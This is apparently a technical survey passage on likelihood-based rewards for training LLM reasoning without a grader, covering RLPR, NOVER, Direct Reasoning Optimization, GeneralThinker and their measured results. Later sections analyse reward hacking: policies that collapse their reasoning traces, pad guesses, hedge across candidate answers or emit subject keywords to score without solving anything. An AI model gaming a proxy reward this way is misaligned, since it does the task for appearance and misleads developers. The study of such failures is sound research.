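### RLPR: averaging the tokens

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, object to a different part of VeriFree's reward. Multiplying token probabilities makes the result depend heavily on the least likely token. In their example, a three-token reference has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one trace and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, a fivefold difference, although the first token is very unlikely after both traces. The averages, 0.537 and 0.550, differ much less. The first token may be unlikely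 only because the policy would have used a synonym, in which case the fivefold difference means little.

RLPR therefore rewards the average probability of the reference answer's *T* tokens:

$$r=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}q_t$$

where *q<sub>t</sub>* is the probability of token *t* given the trace and the earlier tokens of the reference. Averaging has a cost of its own. If a trace wrongly concludes that the pump takes 4 hours, the policy might give "3" a probability of 0.01 and then "hours" 0.95. The average is 0.48, even though the policy almost certainly won't give the right answer. A trace that correctly reaches 3 hours, with probabilities of 0.84 and 0.95, scores 0.90. The ranking is right, but half of the score comes from a word that was easy to predict.

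To correct for this, RLPR computes the same average with no reasoning, *r*₀, and subtracts it:

$$\hat r=\min\big(1,\max(0,\,r-r_0)\big)$$

If "3 hours" scores 0.53 without reasoning, the correct trace earns 0.37. The wrong trace would earn −0.05, which the formula raises to 0. Under GRPO, subtracting *r*₀ alone would change nothing, since *r*₀ is the same for every trace in the group and cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. The cut-off at zero does have an effect, because it gives the same reward to all traces that are no better than not reasoning.

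The third part of RLPR removes questions whose responses all get nearly the same reward, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation would turn meaningless differences into full-sized advantages. With a checker, developers can drop the questions that all responses get right or all get wrong. Continuous rewards are almost never exactly equal, so RLPR drops a question if the standard deviation of its rewards is below a threshold, which follows a moving average from recent steps.

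Yu's team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions from Ma and colleagues' web collection. They evaluated every policy themselves:

| Training | Average of seven benchmarks | TheoremQA | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.9 | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| VeriFree | 49.4 | 47.6 | 49.0 |
| General-Reasoner (with a grader) | 52.0 | 52.1 | 51.7 |
| Rule-based verifier | 52.6 | 52.2 | 54.9 |
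| RLPR | 53.6 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

VeriFree's published results covered only Qwen3, so Yu's team retrained it on Qwen2.5-7B with the official code. They tried two prompts and kept the better one. They also trained the policy with the rule-based verifier themselves, but the General-Reasoner row appears to be Ma and colleagues' published model. VeriFree and General-Reasoner used different training questions from RLPR, so the gaps between their results and RLPR's don't come from the reward alone.

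The fairest comparison is with the rule-based verifier, which used the same questions. RLPR leads it by 1 point, and much of that lead comes from TheoremQA, a set of problems that require applying theorems. The lead is larger with Llama 3.1 8B (42.3 against 38.5) and smaller with Gemma 2 2B (26.0 against 25.3). RLPR's largest leads over VeriFree are on TheoremQA among the general tests and Minerva Math among the mathematical ones. GPT-4.1 helped to score both benchmarks, so those leads depend partly on a language model's judgement.

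Yu and colleagues also removed one part of RLPR at a time:

| Version | TheoremQA | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|
| Full RLPR | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| Without subtracting the no-reasoning score | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| Without filtering questions | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| Product of the probabilities instead of the average | 33.5 | 34.2 |

With the product, the policy ended up worse than before training. VeriFree's developers kept only questions with reference answers under seven tokens, so this isn't a fair test of VeriFree, which scored 47.6 and 49.0 in the same study. The result does suggest that VeriFree needs that restriction and that averaging allows training on longer answers.

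A smaller test measured the reward directly. People labelled eight responses to each of 100 questions as right or wrong, and the researchers checked how often each reward ranked a right response above a wrong one, counting ties as half. On general questions, rules scored 0.61 and General-Verifier 0.69. RLPR's reward did better than both, even when computed by a model with 0.5 billion parameters. This measure puts yes-or-no graders at a disadvantage because they can't rank two responses that receive the same verdict. Still, a score of 0.69 means General-Verifier was often wrong on these questions.

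### NOVER: ranking the traces

NOVER's developers wanted a reward for tasks such as translation and storytelling, where a reference answer can be hundreds of tokens long. They start from perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. It is 1 if the model predicts every token with certainty, and higher otherwise. For a trace of |*z*| tokens, *NOVER* defines

$$P(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q_t}{T\,N(z)}\right),\qquad N(z)=\max(1,\,1+\log|z|)$$

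Dividing by *T* stops long references from scoring worse than short ones. *N* adjusts for trace length in a way that favours longer traces. Lengthening the trace from 100 to 400 tokens raises *N* from 5.6 to 7.0, so the longer trace gets the same perplexity as the shorter one when its average log-loss on the reference is 25% higher.

NOVER doesn't use the perplexity itself as the reward, because its size varied so much between examples that training became unstable. It sorts the valid responses in each group from lowest to highest perplexity and rewards their rank:

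$$R_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{n-\mathrm{rank}_i+1}{n}&\text{if }\mathrm{rank}_i\le k\\[4pt]0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For tasks with one right answer, *k* is 1, so only the best trace earns a reward. For open-ended tasks, *k* equals *n*, so the rewards in a group of eight fall from 1 to 0.125 in steps of 0.125.

Ranking makes the reward immune to extreme values but discards the size of the differences. With *k* = 1 and eight valid responses, this reward on its own always gives the best trace an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. It does so even if all eight traces are equally useless and the best one ranked first by chance, whereas RLPR would drop such a group.

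Responses also earn rewards for using the required tags and for efficiency. A response with the wrong tags earns no reward of any kind. The efficiency reward is the share of the other responses that are both longer and worse than the one being scored, which counteracts the preference for length in *N*.

The model that computes the perplexity is a slowly updated copy of the policy. Every 100 steps, NOVER sets it to a mixture of 90% its old parameters and 10% the policy's current ones. After 1,000 steps, the starting parameters still make up 35% of the copy. The scores therefore stay fairly steady while the policy changes, and the copy doesn't fall as far behind as a frozen model would. (The developers added the slow updates and the efficiency reward after some runs had failed, as the next section describes.)

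They trained Qwen2.5 models separately on seven tasks, usually with 2,000 examples each. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the open-ended answers:

| Task | 7 billion, supervised fine-tuning | 7 billion, NOVER |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Reasoning | 27.5% | 38.2% |
| General Thoughts | 45.2% | 61.8% |
| WebInstruct | 33.5% | 36.6% |
| Story writing | 37.9% | 50.8% |
| Emotional understanding | 47.7% | 49.2% |
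| Understanding other people's beliefs | 57.1% | 67.8% |
| Translation | 23.3% | 26.8% |
| Average | 38.9% | 47.3% |

For the 3-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 30.5% to 39.4%. The fine-tuned models had learned to answer directly, so these gains reflect both reasoning and NOVER's particular reward. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 34.6% when it reasoned before answering.

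Fine-tuning beat NOVER on an eighth task, FANToM, by 29.7% to 23.4% with the larger model. Some of the task's questions have no answer, such as what a character thought of a film when that character had missed the conversation about it. Fine-tuned models copied the refusals in the training data. NOVER can reinforce only responses that the policy already writes, and the policy almost never refused. NOVER also leaves out the answer term, which would have trained the policy on the refusals directly.

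NOVER also reversed the method for story writing. The policy wrote a story in place of the reasoning trace, followed by an assessment of the story, and the reference was a set of criteria for a good story. The policy thus learned to write stories that made a favourable assessment likely. Accuracy rose from 50.8% to 64.4% without any example stories in training.

### Finding the tokens that depend on the reasoning

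Averaging works less well as the reference gets longer, because most of the reference's tokens have little to do with the reasoning. In *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) examined a task in which the policy revises a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments. In one trace the policy correctly worked out what to change, and in another it gave up, but the second trace got the higher plain likelihood score. The likelihood of only three tokens in the reference revision varied noticeably with the reasoning. Across the datasets they inspected, such tokens typically made up 2% to 3% of the reference, and often less than 1% in legal contracts.

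Their reward gives more weight to the tokens whose probability varies most between traces:

$$r_i=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{e^{\omega\sigma_t}}{\sum_{s}e^{\omega\sigma_s}}\;\mathrm{clip}(q_{i,t},\lambda_{\text{low}},\lambda_{\text{high}})$$

Here *q<sub>i,t</sub>* is the probability of token *t* after trace *i*, and σ<sub>t</sub> is its standard deviation across the group. The constant ω sets how much extra weight the reward gives to tokens whose probability varies across the group. Clipping removes changes in the probability of tokens that are nearly certain or nearly impossible, and these changes mostly reflect wording.

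Suppose a reference has 100 tokens, and two of them each have a probability of 0.8 after a good trace and 0.2 after a bad one. The plain average differs by only 0.012 between the traces, which small random changes in the other 98 tokens can easily hide. With ω = 10, the two tokens get 29% of the weight if the others don't vary, and the difference grows to 0.17.

This reward still doesn't show when a whole group of answers is bad. In the paragraph task, some groups contained no real revision, yet the policy still learned from the differences between the answers in each group, and training eventually collapsed. Xu and colleagues therefore have a copy of the policy write a few yes-or-no criteria for each question and judge the policy's answers against them. Training skips a group if too few answers meet a criterion, or if the highest-scoring traces lead to answers that miss too many criteria.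 This brings back a language model as a judge, but its verdicts only affect whether training uses a group, not the size of the reward.

Across datasets on scientific writing, medicine, contracts and finance, the full method beat the baselines and reached comparable performance up to two to three times faster.

### Finding the parts of the trace that helped

All these rewards give one score to the whole trace, so a useful calculation and a pointless digression get the same advantage. Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, use the reference answer a second time to tell them apart. They first reward each trace with the log-probability of the reference, as LaTRO does but without the penalty. They then put the reference in the prompt and compute how likely each token of the trace becomes, compared with its probability under the starting policy without the reference:

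$$d_t=\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid x,y^*,z_{<t})-\log\pi_0(z_t\mid x,z_{<t})$$

Tokens with a high *d<sub>t</sub>* fit the reference answer better, so they get a larger advantage. After rescaling and clipping, the adjustment can change a token's advantage by at most a tenth and can't reverse its sign.

The controls are useful in themselves, because every policy had the same training questions:

| Reward | Mathematics and science | General knowledge |
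|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.8% | 31.2% |
| Right or wrong | 31.5% | 34.6% |
| Log-probability of the reference | 31.5% | 36.4% |
| GeneralThinker | 34.0% | 37.0% |

The log-probability reward did as well as a right-or-wrong reward in mathematics and science, and better on general questions. GeneralThinker's further gain of 2.5 points in the first column is less impressive than it looks, because more than half of it comes from solving four more questions on a 40-question mathematics test. Without the limits on the adjustment, accuracy on general questions fell to 34.3%, below that of the plain log-probability reward. Piao and Park also warn that a token may fit the reference answer because it gives the answer away, not because it helped to find it.

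### The formulas side by side

In the table, *p* is the probability of the whole reference answer after a trace, and *q<sub>t</sub>* is the probability of token *t* in that answer. The weights *w<sub>t</sub>* are larger for tokens affected by the reasoning.

| Method | Reward for the trace | Weight of the answer term | Needs besides the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFree | $p$ | $p$ | short reference answers |
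| LaTRO | $\log p-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z\mid x)}{\pi_0(z\mid x)}$ | 1 | a frozen copy of the starting policy |
| JEPO (group version) | change in $\log\frac1n\sum_j p_j$ due to the trace | $p_i/\sum_j p_j$, times an adjustable factor | a penalty for wrong formatting and a frozen copy of the starting policy |
| RLPR | $\frac1T\sum_t q_t$ minus the same score without reasoning, kept between 0 and 1 | none | one extra pass per question and a filter for low spread |
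| NOVER | rank of the length-adjusted perplexity | none | a slowly updated copy of the policy, plus format and efficiency rewards |
| Direct Reasoning Optimization | $\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{clip}(q_t)$ | none | yes-or-no criteria and a model to judge answers against them |
| GeneralThinker | $\log p$, then adjusted for each token of the trace | none | a frozen copy of the starting policy and two extra passes per response |

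## What is risked when the grader is dropped

Dropping the grader removes every exploit that worked by fooling it, because a likelihood reward does not score the policy's own answer. But the reward then depends on the exact wording of one reference answer and on the probabilities of a model that training keeps changing. Experiments have demonstrated some of the failures these dependencies can cause, while others are still conjecture.

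### One wording counts

VeriFree rewards only the stored wording of an answer. Suppose the reference answer is 8/5 and the model samples four reasoning traces. One works in fractions and receives a reward of 0.8. Two work in decimals, reach 1.6, and receive 0.2 each. The last is wrong and receives 0.01. Each decimal trace then has an advantage of −0.14, so training makes their correct reasoning less likely because it uses decimals.

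If the reference answers always use fractions, the policy can learn to finish with a fraction, and little is lost. Policies in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues adapted to wrongful rejections in much the same way. But if the reference answer is 8/5 for one question and 1.6 for the next, the policy has no consistent format to learn.

Zhou and colleagues tested how much using a single reference answer hurts VeriFree. They took a model trained on about 12,000 mathematics problems with a rule-based verifier, had it answer the same problems, and kept the answers the verifier accepted as a set of equivalent answers for each problem. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy once on the original references and once on the extended sets. The extended sets only slightly improved results on four mathematics benchmarks.

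That is reassuring for mathematics, where most answers have one usual form, but it is weaker evidence for medicine or law, where two correct answers may share hardly any words. The repair wouldn't work in those fields, because building the sets required a program that recognises equivalent answers, and developers turn to likelihood rewards when they have no such program. Gupta and Joshi cite later work in which probability rewards still gave correct paraphrases too little credit.

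Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, propose a softer match. The policy writes its own answer *a* again, and the reward is the probability of the reference averaged over the traces that could have led to *a*:

$$R(a)=\frac{\sum_j \pi_\theta(a\mid x,z_j)\,\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z_j)}{\sum_j \pi_\theta(a\mid x,z_j)}$$

Answers that mean the same thing tend to follow the same traces, so a differently worded answer can still earn something. In the pump example, with three sampled traces, the probabilities might be:

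| Trace | "3 hours" (reference) | "180 minutes" | "4 hours" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in hours | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Works in minutes | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Makes a slip | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| **Reward for giving this answer** | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.03 |

Exact matching would give "180 minutes" no reward. Here it gets half the reward of the reference wording and ten times that of the wrong answer.

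When Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on general questions, this reward led to a higher average score than exact matching, a rule-based verifier, General-Verifier or VeriFree. When they trained on mathematics, it did about as well as the rule-based verifier. But the general benchmarks were again multiple-choice tests, which don't show whether a policy can handle freely worded answers.

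The softer match also gives some credit to wrong answers. In one training example, the answer 13 scored 0.313 when the reference was 14. Xiao's team regard this as sensible partial credit, but rewarding near misses led Egashira's policies to settle for approximate answers. An empty answer is less of a worry, because if the policy is equally likely to write an opening brace after every trace, the brace earns the average probability of the reference and its advantage is about zero.

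The method takes more compute than VeriFree because it scores every answer after every trace. With 16 traces per question, it needs up to 272 forward passes, compared with 16 for VeriFree, though identical answers can share a calculation.

### Long answers have almost no probability

If the policy gives each token of a 100-token reference a probability of 0.7, the whole answer has a probability of 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10¹⁶. A better trace might raise every token to 0.72. This makes the answer 17 times as likely but raises VeriFree's reward by only 5 in 10¹⁵, far too little to change the policy. The log-probability rises by 2.8, which is large enough to use. Short answers avoid the problem, since six tokens at 0.7 each have a joint probability of 0.12.

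In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (February 2026), Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues compared the main rewards on both kinds of answer. They trained two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, each with about 3 billion parameters. Two of their datasets, MATH and DeepScaleR, have short mathematical answers. The other two, NuminaProof and Alpaca, have about 50,000 training examples each. NuminaProof contains theorems with written proofs, and Alpaca contains everyday instructions with mostly long answers.

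The table shows results for long answers. Each cell gives the perplexity of held-out reference answers, where lower is better, followed by the average trace length in tokens. The lengths include the formatting tags, so a length of 5 tokens means the trace is empty.

| Reward | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.62 (474) | 3.27 (226) | 3.85 (134) | 4.04 (84) |
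| Probability (VeriFree) | 3.62 (470) | 3.27 (225) | 4.84 (59) | 3.66 (17) |
| Average token probability (as in RLPR) | 3.05 (9) | 2.78 (10) | 2.59 (9) | 2.46 (15) |
| Log-probability | 3.04 (9) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (14) | 2.44 (17) |
| JEPO | 3.04 (34) | 2.78 (14) | 2.57 (15) | 2.45 (17) |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no trace | 3.04 (5) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (5) | 2.44 (5) |

On proofs, training with VeriFree's reward barely changed either model's performance. On Alpaca, it made one model worse and the other somewhat better, perhaps because some answers are short enough to have a measurable probability.

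The other rewards avoid the vanishing probabilities, and policies trained on them match supervised fine-tuning. But these policies' reasoning traces shrank from hundreds of tokens to a few words, so they had in effect stopped reasoning and were doing what the fine-tuned models do. The logarithm alone can't be the cause, because rewarding average token probability led to the same collapse.

Perplexity measures only how well a policy predicts the reference text. Kwiatkowski's team report no grades for proofs or answers the policies wrote, so a policy without reasoning could write worse proofs than we would expect from these figures.

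### Why the traces collapsed

To find out why traces began to shrink, Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 traces from the untrained model for each of 100 questions per dataset. For a given question, the reference answer tended to be less probable after longer traces. Pooling the proof questions hid this pattern, because the overall correlation between length and probability was slightly positive. But training compares traces for the same question, so it favours the shorter ones.

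Before training, the model also predicted the reference answer better directly after the question than after its own reasoning trace, so shortening the trace is the quickest way to raise the reward at the start of training.

The team tried three remedies on the long answers. The first was a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. The second subtracted a fixed amount of reward for each token by which a trace fell short of a threshold, set between 100 and 500 tokens. Both kept the traces longer but made the reference answers less probable.

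The third remedy was meant to remove the initial disadvantage. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned Llama to write the reference proof after traces that it had generated itself, without training it on the traces. This got the model used to having a trace before the answer. Traces then settled at around 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity still only matched that of supervised fine-tuning, so the reasoning had no measurable benefit.

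On short answers, the traces also shrank early in training with log-probability, but they later recovered to between 300 and 530 tokens. Kwiatkowski's team offer two explanations for the difference, neither of which they have established:

- Long traces may take longer to learn from, because it is harder to tell which of many tokens helped. This would explain the dip and recovery. It doesn't explain why VeriFree's reward caused no dip on the same questions, and it suggests that forcing traces to stay long should have helped.
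- A long answer may give the model room to reason internally while writing it, whereas a short answer requires the reasoning to come first. The team suggest testing this with answers of intermediate length.

The way these methods score an answer probably contributes too. When the policy predicts the 50th token of a reference proof, its context already includes the first 49. Those tokens indicate the proof's approach more reliably than the policy's own plan, which may be for a different valid proof.

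In Tang and colleagues' JEPO experiments on proofs, however, the policies predicted held-out proofs better than fine-tuned ones did. Kwiatkowski's team point out that these experiments trained for about ten times as long as their own, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Reasoning may therefore eventually help on long answers, but with much more compute than it needs on short ones.

A checker doesn't prevent collapse either. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports collapse under ordinary outcome rewards, in training where the policy had to predict a label for a subjective judgement. After about 70 steps, response length fell sharply, because guessing the label directly earned at least as much reward as reasoning first. Collapse seems to be a risk whenever reasoning doesn't improve the reward early in training, which is more likely when the references are long texts.

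### Greedy and sampled accuracy

On short answers, the likelihood rewards did well by one measure and some did badly by another. Kwiatkowski's team tested each policy with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, and with sampling in proportion to the model's own probabilities. The table gives greedy accuracy first and sampled accuracy second:

| Reward | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
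|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match checker | 42.7 / 41.4 | 55.9 / 55.4 | 28.6 / 28.5 | 38.3 / 38.6 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2 / 41.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 38.7 / 36.8 |
| Average token probability | 44.0 / 38.4 | 57.4 / 47.3 | 30.8 / 21.7 | 39.2 / 28.8 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 / 34.7 | 56.8 / 44.2 | 32.4 / 18.0 | 37.9 / 25.8 |

With greedy decoding, the choice of reward hardly matters. With sampling, the policies trained on log-probability lose 9 to 14 points.

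Suppose that after some trace there are two plausible answers, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%. A policy that maximizes the probability of the reference should always give the first answer, and is right 60% of the time. A policy that maximizes log-probability should give the first answer with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, because the logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero. Its greedy answer is still right 60% of the time, but a sampled answer is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

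Because the policy spreads its probability more widely, it is less often confident in a wrong answer. Perplexity was between 1.6 and 2.3 after training on log-probability, compared with 8 to 35 after training with the checker. A developer who wants calibrated probabilities might prefer training on log-probability, but one who samples answers from the finished model would have to lower the sampling temperature to recover the accuracy. Kwiatkowski's team suspect that testing with sampled answers also explains why plain log-probability looked weak on MATH in the JEPO study.

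These tests and the checker used in training both required the final answer to match the reference exactly. An answer of 1.6 was therefore marked wrong when the reference was 8/5, so the comparison can't reveal any harm from learning the reference's wording.

### Scoring well without sound reasoning

The policy writes the trace and also computes the probability used to reward it. This is less dangerous than it sounds for VeriFree, because its average reward is exactly how often the policy would give the reference answer. On the training questions, the reward therefore can't rise unless exact-match accuracy rises too.

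A policy can state a guess in the first line of its trace and pad out the rest, after which it is almost certain to repeat the guess as its answer. If guesses match the reference 30% of the time and worked solutions do so 60% of the time, their average rewards are about 0.3 and 0.6, so training favours worked solutions. Guessing persists only on questions where it is as accurate as reasoning, and a perfect checker wouldn't prevent it there either.

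*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding a model for matching the final answer leads it to guess and verify instead of deriving the result, because both earn the same reward. The paper leaves the training experiment that could confirm this to later work. If the conjecture is right, the problem affects training with VeriFree as much as training with a checker, so dropping the grader would neither cause it nor fix it.

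VeriFree's guarantee doesn't extend to the other likelihood rewards. Log-probability, for instance, can favour a trace that lists several possible answers over one that settles on the best. Suppose one kind of trace commits to a single answer and is right 60% of the time, leaving the reference a probability of 0.98 when it is right and 0.001 when it is wrong. Another kind always lists three candidates, one of which is correct, and leaves each with a probability of one third:

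| Trace | Average probability | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to one answer | 0.59 | −2.8 |
| Lists three candidates | 0.33 | −1.1 |

VeriFree rewards the first kind more, while a log-probability reward favors the second. This follows from arithmetic alone, and Kwiatkowski's team don't report traces of this kind. But their policies' sampled answers vary widely, which suggests a preference for hedging, though it may not show in the traces.

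### Failures in NOVER's early runs

The clearest demonstrated failures come from *NOVER*, whose reward ranks traces by an adjusted perplexity of the reference. Its developers call the problem the "curse of proxy", meaning that a policy can exploit the errors in any stand-in for the real goal. They followed the length of the responses during training with different parts of the method switched on:

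| Parts in use | What happened |
|---|---|
| Format reward and perplexity ranking | Responses either grew into long, garbled text with broken tags or shrank to almost nothing |
| With slow updates of the scoring model | Much more stable, with an occasional explosion in length |
| With the efficiency reward, and no other reward for broken tags | Training partly recovered from each failure, then failed again |
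| The full method | Stable |

The developers attribute both failures to a growing mismatch between the policy and the model that scores it. The formula may have contributed to the long responses, because its length adjustment favours longer traces.

In the collapsed runs, a trace might contain only a keyword naming the question's academic subject. A word such as "thermodynamics" could plausibly make the reference's vocabulary more likely without solving anything. If so, the trace earned reward without reasoning, though the experiment tracked response length and did not isolate the keyword's effect.

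The full method apparently solved both problems. *NOVER* reports a run of more than 200,000 steps without an explosion or collapse, compared with a limit of 5,000 steps for its ordinary runs.

They also compared NOVER with graders on the general web questions where Gemini 2.0 Flash and General-Verifier had failed:

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to reason | 24.2% | 29.2% |
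| General-Verifier | 18.3% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, lenient prompt | 21.4% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, strict prompt | training failed | 21.6% |
| NOVER | 28.1% | 36.6% |

NOVER was the only reward that clearly improved both policies. But its developers had revised it several times after seeing it fail, while the main fix they tried for the graders was a stricter prompt. General-Verifier also worked well in Zhou's experiments, which used different policies and deducted reward for badly formed answers. The table is good evidence that a revised likelihood reward can beat an unrevised grader, but it doesn't show how such a reward would compare with the more robust graders.

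### Long traces that score alike

*Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a problem with long traces. It measured how well the probability of the reference answer separates good traces from bad ones. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, short traces earned clearly different rewards depending on whether they ended in right or wrong answers, but the difference narrowed as traces got longer. The spread of rewards within a group also shrank.

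This matters most for methods that divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. RLPR's filter removes groups whose rewards vary little, but only after the policy has generated them, so it doesn't save that computing time.

Kao and colleagues also offer a proof that rewards for long traces converge. The proof assumes that the parts of the log-probability specific to each trace become more and more alike, which is much of what it is meant to show, so the measurements are stronger evidence. The measurements still leave some doubt about the cause, because long traces probably come more often from hard questions, where the policy may be poor at distinguishing correct traces from incorrect ones at any length.

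Before generating any traces, their remedy skips many of the questions on which the policy is most uncertain when asked for a direct answer. It also penalizes the longer traces in a group, but only if even the shortest is long for the batch and all the rewards are close together. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, it averaged 58.0% over seven benchmarks, compared with 56.2% for RLPR. After 320 steps, the policy had generated 62% fewer tokens than under RLPR.

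Such a penalty risks pushing the policy towards the collapse described above. Applying it from the first step instead of waiting 160 steps lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points on three general benchmarks. Even with the delay, accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 43.4% to 40.7%. Kao's team think this may be because the policy had fewer chances to learn from problems that need long reasoning.

### Wrong reference answers

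All of these methods treat the stored answer as correct, but sometimes it is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used programming test, are wrong, and an audit that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of questions about databases.

The survey also describes experiments by Zhu and Kang, who replaced correct references with the model's own wrong answers. Replacing 10% of the references lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8 points. A mathematical correction for noisy rewards failed even when it used the true error rates, and only rechecking the references helped.

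A grader gives little protection here, because its job is to compare answers with the same wrong reference. Dropping it can still make matters worse. Suppose the dataset wrongly has "4 hours" as the answer to the pump question. After three sound traces, the policy gives that answer probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.002, and after a muddled one it gives it 0.05:

| Reward | Advantage of the muddled trace | Average advantage of the sound traces |
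|---|---|---|
| Exact-match checker | usually no update | usually no update |
| Probability (VeriFree) | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Probability, divided by the standard deviation | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Log-probability | +3.7 | −1.2 |

The checker rejects all four sampled answers about 95% of the time, so the policy usually learns nothing from the question with the wrong reference answer. VeriFree changes the policy only slightly. A log-probability reward strongly favours the muddled trace, and in methods with a full-weight answer term, training also pushes the policy to write "4 hours" after sound reasoning. These results are calculated from the formulas, not measured in a training experiment, and they assume that the policy rarely gives the wrong reference answer. If that answer is one of the policy's own common mistakes, as in Zhu and Kang's experiments, even a checker will often reward it.

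Developers of likelihood methods have mostly dealt with this by cleaning the data. Zhou and colleagues filtered VeriFree's questions with Qwen2.5-72B, and GPT-4.1 filtered the 77,000 questions that Kao's team reused from RLPR. Both projects removed the language-model grader from training but still relied on a strong language model to filter the data beforehand.

The policy's probabilities could help find the remaining errors in the reference answers. If most traces for a question agree on an answer and the reference has almost no probability after any of them, the reference may be wrong. The same pattern appears when the policy is consistently mistaken, or when it is right but words the answer differently, so someone still has to check the flagged questions.
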